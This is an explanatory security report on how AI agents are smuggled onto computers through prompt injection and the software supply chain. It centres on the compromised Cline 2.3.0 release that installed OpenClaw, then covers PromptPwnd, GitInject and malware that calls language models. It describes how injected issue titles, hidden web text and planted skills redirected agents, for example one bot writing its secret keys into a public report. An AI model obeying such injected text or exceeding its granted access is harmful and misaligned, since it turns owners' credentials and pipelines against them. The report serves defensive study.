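# How an AI agent can be smuggled onto a computer through prompt injection and the software supply chain, and what defends against it

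## What does it mean to smuggle an AI agent onto a computer?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act on a computer, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages. People install agents to write code, answer email and do tasks on the web. Smuggling an agent onto a computer means getting one to work there for someone else without the owner's consent. An attacker can hide an agent inside a software update that the user wants, or plant text that redirects an agent already on the machine.

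Attackers have two main ways to get an AI agent onto a computer. One is prompt injection, which means placing text where a model will read it so that the model follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. The other is the software supply chain, which includes the packages, updates, build systems and marketplaces through which software reaches a machine. Supply-chain attacks are much older than language models. Prompt injection was named only in 2022 and has no complete defense.

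### What an agent consists of

An AI agent consists of at least one generative AI model plus scaffolding software that gives the model tools and lets it take a range of actions, according to NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency asking industry how it secures these systems. The scaffolding is also commonly called the harness.

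A model by itself only produces text. The harness turns that text into action by running a loop. It sends the model a block of text containing standing instructions, the user's request and a list of the available tools. The model's reply may include a request to use a tool, such as opening a file or running a command. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the block of text and sends everything back. The loop ends when the model replies with an answer and no tool request. Many harnesses also keep a memory of notes that the agent saves in one session and reads in a later one.

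How much harm an agent can do depends heavily on its credentials, which are the passwords, keys and login sessions that the harness can use on the owner's behalf. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, gives the example of an invented company that lets an agent handle purchasing, with broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises one minor tool in the agent's workflow and thereby gains the power to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took these actions.

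### Where the model runs

Most agents use a hosted model. The harness runs on the user's computer and sends each block of text over the internet to a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, along with an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to bill. "An agent on a laptop" is therefore usually a small program on the laptop and a very large model in a data centre. The provider can filter the text going to and from the model and cancel the key.

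A local model runs on the user's own hardware, with no provider in between. *Local models*, a page of the manual for OpenClaw, the agent described below, recommends at least two fully equipped Mac Studio computers or an equivalent set of graphics processors, at about $30,000 or more, for comfortable use. A single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory is enough only for lighter work. These figures will date quickly, but an ordinary office laptop is plainly poorly suited to running a local model. The developers add that local models run without the provider's filters, and that small or heavily compressed ones are easier to manipulate.

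An attacker smuggling in an agent has to choose where its model runs, and each option has a drawback. A hosted model needs a working key and a network connection, and a defender can look for both. A local model needs hardware that few victims own. The attacker could run the model on a separate server, which avoids the commercial provider but still leaves network traffic to find.

### OpenClaw, a self-hosted agent

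OpenClaw, which is free and open source, is the best-known agent that people run on their own machines. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version in November 2025 as Warelay, and after several name changes it became OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. By early March, about 247,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had starred it. A non-profit foundation now looks after the project.

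OpenClaw's developers describe it as a gateway between chat apps and AI agents. The owner runs one program, the Gateway, on a laptop or server and messages the agent from a phone through Telegram, WhatsApp, Signal or a similar service. The Gateway can run as a background service, so the agent stays available when nobody is at the computer, and it can start jobs on a schedule. It usually calls a model that runs elsewhere, using the owner's API key. The Gateway also holds the agent's credentials, configuration and connections to the chat services, according to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, so anyone who controls the Gateway controls these too.

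According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, the agent can run arbitrary commands, read and write files, use network services and, if it has access to a chat channel, message anyone. By default it runs commands directly on the host computer without asking for approval. The owner can switch on a sandbox, which limits the files, programs and network addresses the agent can reach. The developers say the lack of approval prompts is intentional, a convenience for a single trusted owner.

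Some default settings keep strangers from talking to the agent. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, the Gateway on a regular installation accepts connections only from the same machine, and most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code instead of passing the message to the agent. These settings do not help when the agent reads something a stranger wrote. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* acknowledges that even if only the owner can message the agent, a web page, an email, an attachment or a pasted log can carry hostile instructions.

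For that reason, the project's maintainers act on a report of prompt injection only if the attack also gets past a policy, a login check or a sandbox. This rule is defensible because they tell owners to assume that the model can be manipulated and to limit the damage by other means. But an owner who keeps the default settings has few of those protections in place.

Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) is stricter, advising organisations that must try the software to confine it to a dedicated virtual machine or a separate computer, with credentials created for it and no sensitive data. It gives the reason that a self-hosted agent has two supply chains, one of untrusted code and one of untrusted instructions, which feed the same loop.

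OpenClaw is not malware, but whether it is a welcome assistant or an intrusion on a given computer depends on who installed it and whose instructions it follows.

### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Prompt injection can be direct or indirect. In a direct injection, the attacker writes to the agent as any user might. In an indirect injection, the attacker leaves text where the agent will later read it. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides an instruction in a CV to approve it, and the model follows the instruction instead of treating it as part of the material to be judged.

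David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote the article in December 2025 for security staff who thought they recognised the problem. SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of SQL into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers learned to prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input separately, so that the database never interprets the input as a command. The fix works because a database handles commands and data differently.

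A language model has no such distinction built in. It receives a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments, and predicts the next one. The owner's request, the developer's rules and a stranger's email are all part of that sequence. Developers can train a model to give priority to certain instructions, mark outside text as data or scan it for suspicious phrases. These measures make a successful attack less likely, but David C thinks they try to add a distinction that the technology itself lacks, and that prompt injection may never be fixed in the way SQL injection was.

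He proposes another comparison, to the "confused deputy", which is security engineers' term for a program that has privileges and can be tricked into using them on behalf of someone who has none. An ordinary confused deputy can be fixed, but he argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so designers should plan for it to be fooled. An injection could then do as much damage as an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools.

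Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, explains the same weakness by looking at the harness. An agent should rank the sources of its instructions: first its developer, then the operator who deploys it, then the user, and last the environment, which includes everything its tools return. Most agents feed tool results back to the model without marking how far to trust them, so text from the least trusted source can end up steering the plan. Chu traces every attack on the tool layer in a collection of 116 papers to this inversion of the ranking. One person did all the classifying and no second reader checked it, so "every" deserves some caution, but the mechanism itself is hard to dispute. David C places the fault in the model, where it may be permanent, while Chu attributes it to a failure to enforce the ranking. Their practical conclusions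 overlap, because David C also wants the firm limits to sit outside the model, in ordinary code that restricts what the agent can do.

### How software reaches a machine

Modern programs use components that other people wrote. Developers download these components, called packages, from a public package registry such as npm (for JavaScript) or PyPI (for Python). A package usually depends on others, so a developer who chooses one may install dozens. Some packages contain an install script, which is code that runs automatically during installation, before the developer has used the package.

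Maintainers traditionally prove their right to release a new version of a package with a secret called a publishing token. Anyone who steals the token can publish under the maintainer's name. Many projects leave releases to a build pipeline, a set of automated jobs that test, package and release the software. An attacker who gets into the pipeline may be able to steal the token or alter the software. Trusted publishing replaces the stored token with a short-lived credential that a verified build job presents to the registry. A provenance attestation is a signed record linking a released package to the source code and build job that produced it.

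Agents have added new channels, including skills and tool servers. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads to learn a task. OpenClaw users often find skills on a public registry called ClawHub. Microsoft's security staff regard adding a skill as "basically installing privileged code", since it works with whatever access the agent has. A tool server is a program that offers tools to an agent, usually through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Chu notes that a malicious server can hide instructions in its tool descriptions, which the agent reads to choose among the tools. Skills and tool servers belong to both of the supply chains Microsoft describes, because each can deliver code and text that can sway the agent in the same download.

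### Four cases

People use "rogue agent" loosely for situations that call for different responses. In the first, an attacker installs a legitimate agent without the computer owner's consent. This happened in February 2026, when an unauthorised update to the coding tool Cline installed OpenClaw on users' machines. The agent's own code need not be malicious.

In the second, someone builds an agent to do harm. This is ordinary malware, except that a model chooses some of the steps a programmer would otherwise have fixed in advance.

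In the third case, an attacker takes over an agent that its owner chose. MITRE (2026), a US non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, examined several examples involving OpenClaw. Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer built a web page with hidden text that led the agent to run a script. The script added lasting instructions to the agent's future prompts, and the researchers could then send it new commands from a remote server. Other researchers hid a malicious prompt in a skill and used it to run code on the user's system. Both were demonstrations, so they show that the attack works, but not how often criminals use it.

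An agent that copies itself onto further machines is the fourth case, and it can begin as any of the other three.

Telling an unwanted agent from a hijacked one matters most during clean-up. The owner can delete an unwanted copy of OpenClaw, but may rely on a hijacked one, and the problem may lie in its saved notes rather than its code. MITRE found that OpenClaw's memory stored web pages, the owner's commands and the output of skills in the same way, with no trust levels or expiry date. A planted note can therefore give an attacker persistence, meaning control that survives a restart, an update or a partial clean-up.

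### Five things a smuggled agent needs

In all four cases, the agent helps an attacker only if it has five things: code on the machine, permission to run, access to a model, useful credentials or tools, and a source of instructions. A defence can target any of the five, since removing one stops the agent or leaves it with little to do. Some are harder to obtain than others. An attacker who hijacks an agent the owner chose has to add only instructions, because the owner has already supplied the other four. An attacker who slips a new agent into an update may get the code onto thousands of machines but still have to find a model it can use.

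Code arrives through the channels described above, so registries, maintainers and the people who install packages can all intervene before anything runs. The operating system and its administrator control permissions. On a typical developer's computer, a new program starts with all the rights of the person who launched it, which gives an agent broad access. An organisation can allow only approved programs or let agents run only inside a sandbox.

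Unlike ordinary malware, an AI agent needs access to a model. A new copy of OpenClaw cannot work as an agent until it has that access. According to OpenClaw's developers, its quick setup looks for AI access already present on the computer and reuses it, so the agent is easier to get running on a machine whose owner already uses AI tools. A provider can cut off the access by cancelling the key, and a network administrator can do so by blocking the connection.

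Credentials and tools limit how much damage an agent can do, and the owner has the most control over them. An agent on a spare machine with a throwaway account has little to steal. Instructions are the hardest of the five to control, because an agent that reads nothing from outside is not much use. David C relays a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do only what the owner would let the stranger do.

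## How did a coding tool's update come to install an agent without consent?

Cline is a free, open-source coding agent. Programmers use it as an extension to an editor such as VS Code, or as a command-line program downloaded from npm. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February 2026, someone outside the project used one of Cline's publishing tokens to release version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. For about eight hours, installing the newest version could also install OpenClaw.

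According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the intruder changed only one file from the previous release, the one that lists the package's name, version and scripts. The intruder gave it a new version number and added an install script, which installed the latest OpenClaw from npm for use anywhere on the machine. The program itself was byte-for-byte identical to version 2.2.3, so Cline behaved as before. The security company SafeDep compared the two versions for *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* (2026) and found the same change.

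The token probably came from Cline's build pipeline, where an AI bot had spent seven weeks reading bug reports from strangers.

### A bot that anyone could instruct

Cline's maintainers added the bot on 21 December 2025 to handle issues, GitHub's name for the bug reports and requests that anyone with an account can post. Each new issue started a job on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running build pipelines. The job passed the issue to Anthropic's model Claude through a ready-made component called Claude Code Action. Claude then investigated the problem and wrote a first reply, saving the maintainers some work.

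By default, the component runs only when the person who triggers it has permission to change the project. Cline's maintainers had to turn this restriction off for the bot to answer the public. Rein Daelman had called this setting "extremely dangerous" earlier that month in *PromptPwnd*, an article for the security company Aikido. The maintainers also let the bot run commands and edit files, which it hardly needed to do to sort bug reports. Cline later described the combination as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

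The job copied each issue's title into the prompt, alongside the maintainers' instructions. In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) showed that a stranger could exploit this by writing a title that led Claude to install a package the stranger controlled. The package's install script ran as soon as the installation began, so Claude had no chance to inspect the code first. Khan tested this on his own copy of Cline's repository with his own API key. He says it worked on every attempt but doesn't say how many attempts he made.

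The maintainers had trusted the model to read a title without obeying any instructions in it. They had also trusted every GitHub user with a machine in their build pipeline, probably without thinking of it that way.

### From the bot to the publishing tokens

As a precaution, they had limited the bot's access. Its job could read the source code and write to issues but could not change the code, and the only valuable secret it held directly was the API key for Claude. An intruder who took over the job might have run up a bill or posted strange replies, but would have needed a way into a different job to publish software.

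The bot shared a build cache with the job that released a test version of Cline each night. A build cache keeps files between runs so that jobs don't have to download the same components each time. The bot and the release job shared one because GitHub Actions lets every job that runs on a project's main branch read from and write to the same cache, even if nobody set the job up to use it.

GitHub does not let a job overwrite a cache entry, but it deletes old entries when the cache gets too big. An intruder could fill the cache with junk until the genuine entries were deleted, then save altered ones under the same names. Khan notes that GitHub had unintentionally made this easier in November 2025, when it began clearing an overfull cache immediately instead of every 24 hours. The next nightly release would load the altered components and run the intruder's code, because the release job relied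 on a cache that less trustworthy jobs could also write to.

That job held tokens for publishing to npm and to two stores for editor extensions, Microsoft's VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX. Cline used the tokens for test versions, but they could also publish ordinary releases. This was because both extension stores tie a token to the publisher rather than to a particular extension, and on npm Cline released its test and ordinary versions under the same package name. Someone who stole the tokens could have sent an update to any of Cline's users. The company had recently celebrated five million installs.

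The last weakness was a setting at the npm registry. Cline already used trusted publishing, but Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs concluded from the package's records that the maintainers had never switched off publishing with a stored token (*Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, 2026). npm accepted the token as sufficient proof that the release came from Cline.

### Forty days from the first report to the repair

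Khan reported the weakness on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting system and by email to Cline's security address. He wrote to a Cline developer on 8 January, sent the company's chief executive a direct message on 18 January and emailed again on 7 February. He received only what looked like an automatic reply with a ticket number. On 9 February he published his findings, and within 30 minutes the maintainers had removed the bot and begun replacing their credentials.

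They replaced the tokens for the two extension stores, but on npm they deleted the wrong token, and the exposed one kept working. They then checked npm's page of the organisation's tokens, which showed none active because it did not include the exposed token.

Cline had a second chance to catch the mistake. On 10 February Khan received an anonymous email from someone claiming to hold working Cline credentials for npm and OpenVSX, and he forwarded the information to Cline. The company replied the next day that it had revoked every token and found no unauthorised releases. Six days later the intruder published version 2.3.0. Cline then told Khan that he had been right and the company should have investigated more carefully. Its public post-mortem explains the confusion over the tokens but omits the 10 February warning, which makes the error look harder to catch than it was.

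StepSecurity, a company that monitors package registries, flagged the bad release 14 minutes after publication, according to Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*. A named user account had published the release instead of the usual automated job, it had no provenance attestation, and it contained a new install script. But it remained the current version for most of the working morning in California, until the maintainers published a clean version, 2.4.0, at 11:23 a.m., according to the official notice reproduced in the GitLab Advisory Database's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026). Seven minutes later they marked 2.3.0 as deprecated. Deprecation attaches a warning to a version without deleting it, and Plate could still download the files when he wrote his analysis.

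### How far it spread

Likhith put the number of downloads at roughly 4,000. Some headlines reported this as the number of computers affected, including LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), which took its title from another company's blog. But npm counts a download whenever anything fetches a package, including build servers, company mirrors and security scanners, and one person may fetch the same version several times. Plate gives 418,545 downloads of Cline for the 30 days up to the incident, or about 4,600 per eight hours on average. The 4,000 figure is therefore about what Cline's normal traffic, including automated fetches, would produce. The number of affected computers is unknown and probably lower than 4,000.

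Microsoft has better evidence that OpenClaw reached real machines. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the company's threat intelligence team saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations on 17 February and attributed it to the Cline release. The team's statement did not include a number of installations.

OpenClaw probably did nothing on most of those machines. Plate points out that the release neither installed nor started the Gateway as a background service. The install script did not set OpenClaw up, and Likhith's warning of a persistent backdoor that survives a restart applies only after someone has done that. The altered package also contained no API key for a model.

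Cline checked every release on its four distribution channels between 21 December and 17 February and found no other unauthorised version. The official advisory rates the incident as low severity. That seems fair for the damage done, but it understates the danger, because whoever held the token could have put any program in the install script.

### Who did it, and how they got the token

The intruder published with the npm token that Cline had failed to revoke. The nightly release job had access to such a token, and the bot was open to prompt injection from 21 December to 9 February. SafeDep notes that the exact method of theft is unconfirmed, and in its post-mortem Cline says only that an attacker "could" steal a token through the bot. Nobody has publicly identified the intruder.

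Michael Bargury, a security researcher, wrote the most detailed reconstruction, working with Raptor, an investigation tool built on the coding agent Claude Code. In his first note, *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline’s Supply-Chain Compromise*, he says that Raptor picked out a suspicious account and issue in five minutes. His fuller account, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026), relies on GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity that keeps traces of deleted material.

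On 28 January (UTC), an account whose name imitated GitHub's own automation copied Cline's repository. Twelve minutes later it opened an issue on the real project with a prompt injection in the title. It closed the issue within about five minutes and retitled it as a user error. It opened and closed more test issues over the next three days. From 31 January to 3 February, Cline's nightly release job failed in an unusual way. Khan recognised the pattern as a sign of Cacheract, a free tool he had written to demonstrate cache poisoning.

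Khan's article cannot have inspired the attack on the bot, which happened 12 days before he published it, but his earlier tests may well have. He had run them on a publicly visible copy of Cline, and the title used on 28 January closely followed his. Bargury thinks the intruder found the weakness by watching Khan's public activity. Khan has since stressed, in a note carried by the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026), that he did not overtly test Cline's own repository.

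Bargury states his conclusion with "high confidence", and the evidence is strong that this account attacked the bot but weaker for what came next. The intruder had deleted the files that held the main code, and Bargury could not recover them. No public log records the token leaving Cline's pipeline. The link between the January account and the February release rests on timing and opportunity, though it is still by far the most likely explanation. It also corrects the version in Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), where the intruder exploits the flaw eight days after Khan's disclosure. The maintainers had removed the bot by then, so the intruder would already have had the token and only needed to find that it still worked.

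The motive is mostly guesswork. Bargury suspects a bug bounty hunter, someone who looks for security weaknesses for rewards, because the same account had probed a test repository belonging to the software company New Relic a day earlier. He also thinks the choice of OpenClaw points to a demonstration. Plate thought the release seemed more like a prank. Readers on LWN suggested a joke, a publicity stunt or an attempt to inflate OpenClaw's installation figures. If it was a demonstration, it was reckless, because a bounty hunter would normally report a stolen token and stop there.

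### What Cline changed

Cline removed the bot and says that any similar automation in future will have read-only access and be unable to run commands. Jobs that handle publishing secrets no longer use the cache. The company keeps no long-lived npm tokens, so every npm release must now use trusted publishing and carries a provenance attestation. Staff who replace a credential must confirm directly that the old one no longer works, because in February they relied on a misleading management page.

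When Cline published its post-mortem, it was still setting deadlines for answering vulnerability reports, arranging for outside firms to audit its build pipeline, and looking for safer alternatives to its remaining automation credentials. Khan had also advised the company to publish test versions under separate names, with credentials that had no access to the ordinary releases, but Cline's list of repairs does not include that change. Separating them would be most useful on the extension stores, where one publisher's token covers everything the publisher offers.

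### Other projects with the same weakness

Cline's setup was careless but not unusual. Daelman had found the same weakness, which he named PromptPwnd, in build pipelines that used Google's Gemini CLI, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's own AI service. In each case, a job passed a stranger's text to a model and gave the model tools and secrets that the stranger should not have been able to reach.

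His main example was Google's own repository for Gemini CLI, where a bot sorted issues. Aikido's researchers worked on a private copy with test credentials and hid instructions in a bug report. The bot then wrote its secret keys into the report, where anyone could have read them on a public project. The few commands it was allowed to use, mostly for viewing and editing issues, were enough for the attack. Google fixed the problem within four days of Aikido reporting it.

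Daelman also found that keeping a stranger's text out of the prompt gives little protection if the bot can fetch that text itself. When he tested Claude Code Action with a setting that let anyone trigger it, an attacker could almost always extract a privileged GitHub token. Removing the issue title from the prompt would therefore not have been enough to secure Cline's bot.

Aikido says the weakness affected at least five Fortune 500 companies, which it does not name. Aikido sells a scanner for such flaws, and it had confirmed a working attack in only some of the pipelines it examined. Academic researchers have since measured the problem more systematically.

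*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that traces text from public issues and comments to the places where a model or a later script uses it. The researchers ran it on 13,392 AI-assisted jobs from 10,792 repositories. It flagged 519 possible weaknesses, and the researchers confirmed that 496 were exploitable, roughly one for every 27 jobs. Of those 496, 343 were previously unknown. The count measures how often a stranger can get into a pipeline, but not how often the stranger could then publish software, because the researchers did not study links such as Cline's shared cache.

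They also found a route that works even if the bot has no dangerous tools. In a job that labelled issues for OpenAI's Codex project, the model only chose labels, and an ordinary script applied them. A stranger who influenced the model's answer could influence what the script did. Wrong labels are a nuisance at worst, but the same design is dangerous where the script uses the answer for something more important. Few of the ready-made components help their users avoid these mistakes. Only 21 of the 1,033 that Wang and colleagues examined offered an explicit way to control who could start the bot.

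Better models will not necessarily solve this. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 kinds of attack on real GitHub jobs in temporary repositories, using agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline itself. Every provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one serious attack in the configurations tested. The paper notes that leading models increasingly resist instructions in the text of a proposed change, but its most damaging attacks used the special files in which a project's owners leave standing instructions for coding agents. An outsider can add or alter such a file in a proposed change. When the job loaded the change for review, the agent read the outsider's file as though the owners had written it.

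A developer who tests a bot in a simulator may miss this kind of attack. Isbarov and colleagues compared their live results with three established simulators on 69 possible attack routes. Fourteen of the routes worked in the live tests. The best simulator caught four of them, and the other two caught none. Simulated commands returned nothing where the real machine stored a login credential.

The researchers considered only jobs that run without a maintainer's approval, as Cline's bot did. A search in September 2026 found about 30,300 job files on GitHub that mention Claude Code Action, 2,200 that mention Codex, and 1,600 that mention Gemini CLI. Many of these jobs are probably closed to the public, so the figures show how common the tools are, not how many projects are exposed.

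Khan's difficulty in getting an answer is also common. Wang and colleagues prioritized 187 of the unknown weaknesses and tried to alert the maintainers. They had received 26 replies by the time they wrote, and maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 of the reports.

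## What does an agent offer an attacker that ordinary malware does not?

The intruder who published Cline 2.3.0 used it to install OpenClaw, an AI agent, on developers' machines. Code that copied passwords and publishing tokens from those machines would have worked within seconds, so an agent is an odd choice for quick theft. It makes more sense for an attacker who wants to stay on a machine, explore it and adapt to what it contains.

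### Scripts, remote-control tools and agents

An intruder who gets onto a computer can leave behind a fixed script, a remote-control tool or an agent. A fixed script follows steps its programmer chose in advance, such as searching the usual folders for saved passwords and sending them to a server. Running it on another thousand machines takes almost no extra effort, but it will miss any password stored somewhere the programmer didn't think of.

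A remote-control tool lets a human attacker use the machine's screen or command line. The attacker can deal with surprises, but only on a few machines at a time.

An agent offers some of that adaptability without a human operator. Fetterman (2026), in *The Closed Quorum*, an analysis for the security company Cisco Talos, calls this "effort displacement". Earlier uses of AI made criminals faster, but someone still had to choose the targets and direct the tools. If software takes over a whole stage of an attack, that stage can continue while the operator is away.

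| | Fixed script | Remote-control tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptability | Handles only what its programmer foresaw | Matches the skill of the person using it | Can respond to surprises, within the limits of its model and tools |
| Human operator | Nobody after launch | Someone throughout | Someone to set the goal, and often each task |
| Cost | Almost nothing per extra machine | Skilled labour for every machine | Model usage for every step |
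| Reliability | Same result in the same conditions | Varies with the operator | Varies from one run to the next |
| Visibility | Brief activity, but scanners may recognise the code | A known program with a lasting connection | Repeated calls to a model and a trail of commands |
| Outside services | Often just a server to receive stolen data | A relay, often the vendor's own | A model provider or suitable hardware, and often a chat service |

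The closest precedent for a smuggled agent is the abuse of remote-management software. IT departments use programs such as AnyDesk and ScreenConnect to repair staff computers remotely, and criminals have used them for years. In January 2023 the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned of a campaign in which emails led government employees to download genuine copies of both programs. The criminals then used the programs in a refund scam to take money from victims' bank accounts.

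Antivirus software is unlikely to flag AnyDesk, a genuine program that many companies rely on, and the same is true of OpenClaw. But most security teams would still want to know who installed an unexplained copy of AnyDesk on a developer's laptop and who could connect to it.

### Was the Cline payload benign?

In its post-mortem, Cline called the payload "benign" and said OpenClaw "does not pose a security risk", although it admitted that nobody had authorised the installation. Plate also considered the impact low and told affected users they did not need to replace their passwords and keys.

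Others, including Likhith, saw more danger in the software. Microsoft's advice to isolate OpenClaw is hard to reconcile with Cline's assurance, because the bad release installed OpenClaw on the machines developers use for daily work. Perry (2026), in *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams*, classes the agent with the powerful accounts that companies normally guard most closely. On this view, an agent that nobody requested is a risk if it can use all of the owner's permissions, even if its code is not malicious.

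The five things a smuggled agent needs help to separate what the release did from what it made possible.

The release fetched whichever version of OpenClaw was newest, so Cline's users were also unknowingly relying on the security of OpenClaw's own releases that morning. Updating Cline did not remove the agent, so Cline told users to uninstall OpenClaw separately. Anyone who only updated may still have it.

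Permission to run was half there. OpenClaw would have had the user's own rights, but the install script never started it.

The release did not include access to a model, but people who install a coding agent are more likely than most to already have access that OpenClaw could reuse. They are also likely to have valuable credentials, such as keys to cloud services and private source code, which OpenClaw could have reached once it was running.

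The agent had no instructions from the intruder and no obvious way to receive any. Nobody had connected it to a chat account or scheduled a job for it.

Cline correctly described what this release did but was wrong to say that OpenClaw posed no security risk. The installed software was closer to a dormant remote-control tool than to a working backdoor. Turning it into a backdoor would mostly have required configuration, which an install script with the user's rights could have attempted. But that same script could have stolen the user's keys directly, so OpenClaw added fairly little to the danger.

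A botnet (a network of hijacked computers under one operator's control) discovered seven months later had the parts that the Cline release lacked. ThreatDown's *CARBONATO* (2026) reports that it breaks into servers through exposed controls for Docker, a system for running programs in isolated containers. According to The Hacker News' *Carbonato Botnet Compromises Docker Hosts to Deploy Telegram-Controlled Hermes AI Agent* (2026), the botnet installs an existing agent, Hermes Agent, and takes orders through the chat service Telegram, much as an OpenClaw owner might give them.

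In practice, Carbonato's operators have a remote-control tool that accepts instructions in ordinary language. They still direct the work, while the AI generates the commands. They type less and need less technical knowledge, but they still have to pay attention.

### Malware that calls a model while it runs

Some attackers build a model into their own malware instead of installing a ready-made agent. According to *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (Markovic, 2026), the earliest known sample is LameHug, which Ukraine's computer emergency team reported in July 2025. Dataconomy reports that LameHug used a model hosted on Hugging Face to write Windows commands for collecting information about the computer. Google, which calls the malware PROMPTSTEAL, said this was the first time it had observed malware querying a language model in live operations. The task was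 routine, and a programmer could have written the commands in advance.

QUIETVAULT, which Google also saw in real attacks that year, was a more telling case because the attacker didn't need to supply a model. The malware stole credentials, then used AI command-line tools already installed on the victim's machine to look for more.

Two other well-known programs from 2025 were experiments. PROMPTFLUX repeatedly prompted Google's Gemini to rewrite its code so that scanners would not recognise it. PromptLock, which generated ransomware scripts as it ran, was a proof of concept by researchers at New York University. They showed that the techniques were possible, but neither is evidence that criminals had found them useful.

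PROMPTSPY, a backdoor for Android phones, put a model to more practical use. The security company ESET first identified it, and the May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* examined it in more detail. The malware sends a Gemini model a goal and a description of what is on the phone's screen. The model returns an action and a screen position, and the malware performs the tap or swipe.

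ESET had found this loop doing one narrow task, keeping the malicious app pinned in the list of recent apps. The model helps here because a script that always tapped the same spot could fail on a phone with a different layout. Google's analysts noticed that the goal was separate from the main prompt, and concluded that the developers probably meant the module to do other jobs too. PROMPTSPY also supports ordinary remote control, which suggests that its developers did not expect the model to replace a human operator entirely.

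CLOSEDQUORUM goes further in removing the operator. Ordinary malware often waits for orders from a command server, which defenders can identify and block. Fetterman describes CLOSEDQUORUM as a Windows program that instead queries up to four commercial models (DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini). Markovic explains that each model chooses from a short menu of actions that includes stealing data, injecting code and securing lasting access. The malware then carries out the action with the most votes. It is designed to collect passwords and cryptocurrency wallets without further instructions.

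Talos has not confirmed that anyone has used CLOSEDQUORUM in an attack. The public copy contained placeholders instead of model keys, so Fetterman could study the code but not watch the complete system work. Traces in the program linked its developer to posts on criminal forums about stolen payment cards. CLOSEDQUORUM is probably a criminal's unfinished product, further along than a laboratory demonstration.

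Another Windows botnet, x47.c, uses a model more sparingly. Arghire (2026), in *New x47.c Windows Botnet Weaponizes xAI Grok, AI API Draining*, reports that it uses xAI's Grok to choose from predefined actions that help it stay on an infected computer. Its other functions, such as stealing credentials and flooding websites with traffic, also appear in botnets without AI.

### Most attackers keep the agent on their own side

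An attacker can also get many of an agent's benefits without putting it on the victim's computer. The agent runs on the attacker's server and breaks in over the network, as a human intruder would. Much of the agent activity that investigators reported in 2026 seems to have worked this way.

Attackers' use of agents increased quickly during the year. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group was still mainly describing how AI made attackers more productive at researching targets, writing deceptive messages and writing malware. By November, its analysts had seen attackers let agents carry out whole stages of live intrusions (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). Several groups of attackers were using open-source frameworks made for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. In November, the FBI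 issued an alert about one of these frameworks, ARTEX, which attackers had used since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare and other sectors.

In one operation, a group of AI agents went from a published software fix to an attack without a person in between. The agents compared popular web applications before and after a security update, worked out what the update had repaired, and wrote and ran an attack against sites that had not installed it. Google's analysts found the operation's server exposed on the internet. It held data stolen from victims, so this was more than a test.

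Other reports suggest how quickly and widely attackers can operate with agents. *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a criminal who used a team of agents for financial gain. *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* (Arghire, 2026) reports that at least three attackers had misused the open-source platform, both for theft and to keep access to victims' systems. An ordinary coding agent can also be enough. *Russian hacker turns Gemini CLI into a hacking agent, creates small-scale botnet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the hacker built the botnet with Google's coding agent after claiming to be an authorised tester.

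These cases weaken the argument for smuggling an agent onto the victim's machine. An attacker who runs the agent on their own computers can choose the model, correct its errors and hide the prompts and keys from the victim's security team. An agent on the victim's machine has advantages mainly when it can use something local, such as the owner's AI account, files and open login sessions, or when it has to keep working without a connection to the attacker. An attacker can also combine the two approaches by planting a small remote-control tool on the victim's machine and having an agent elsewhere operate it.

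### How far a current model can get alone

The strongest recent evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In December 2026 it published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AI Security Institute, 2026) explains that the designers planted no weak path into the network, as they had in earlier simulations, so the models had to discover their own way in.

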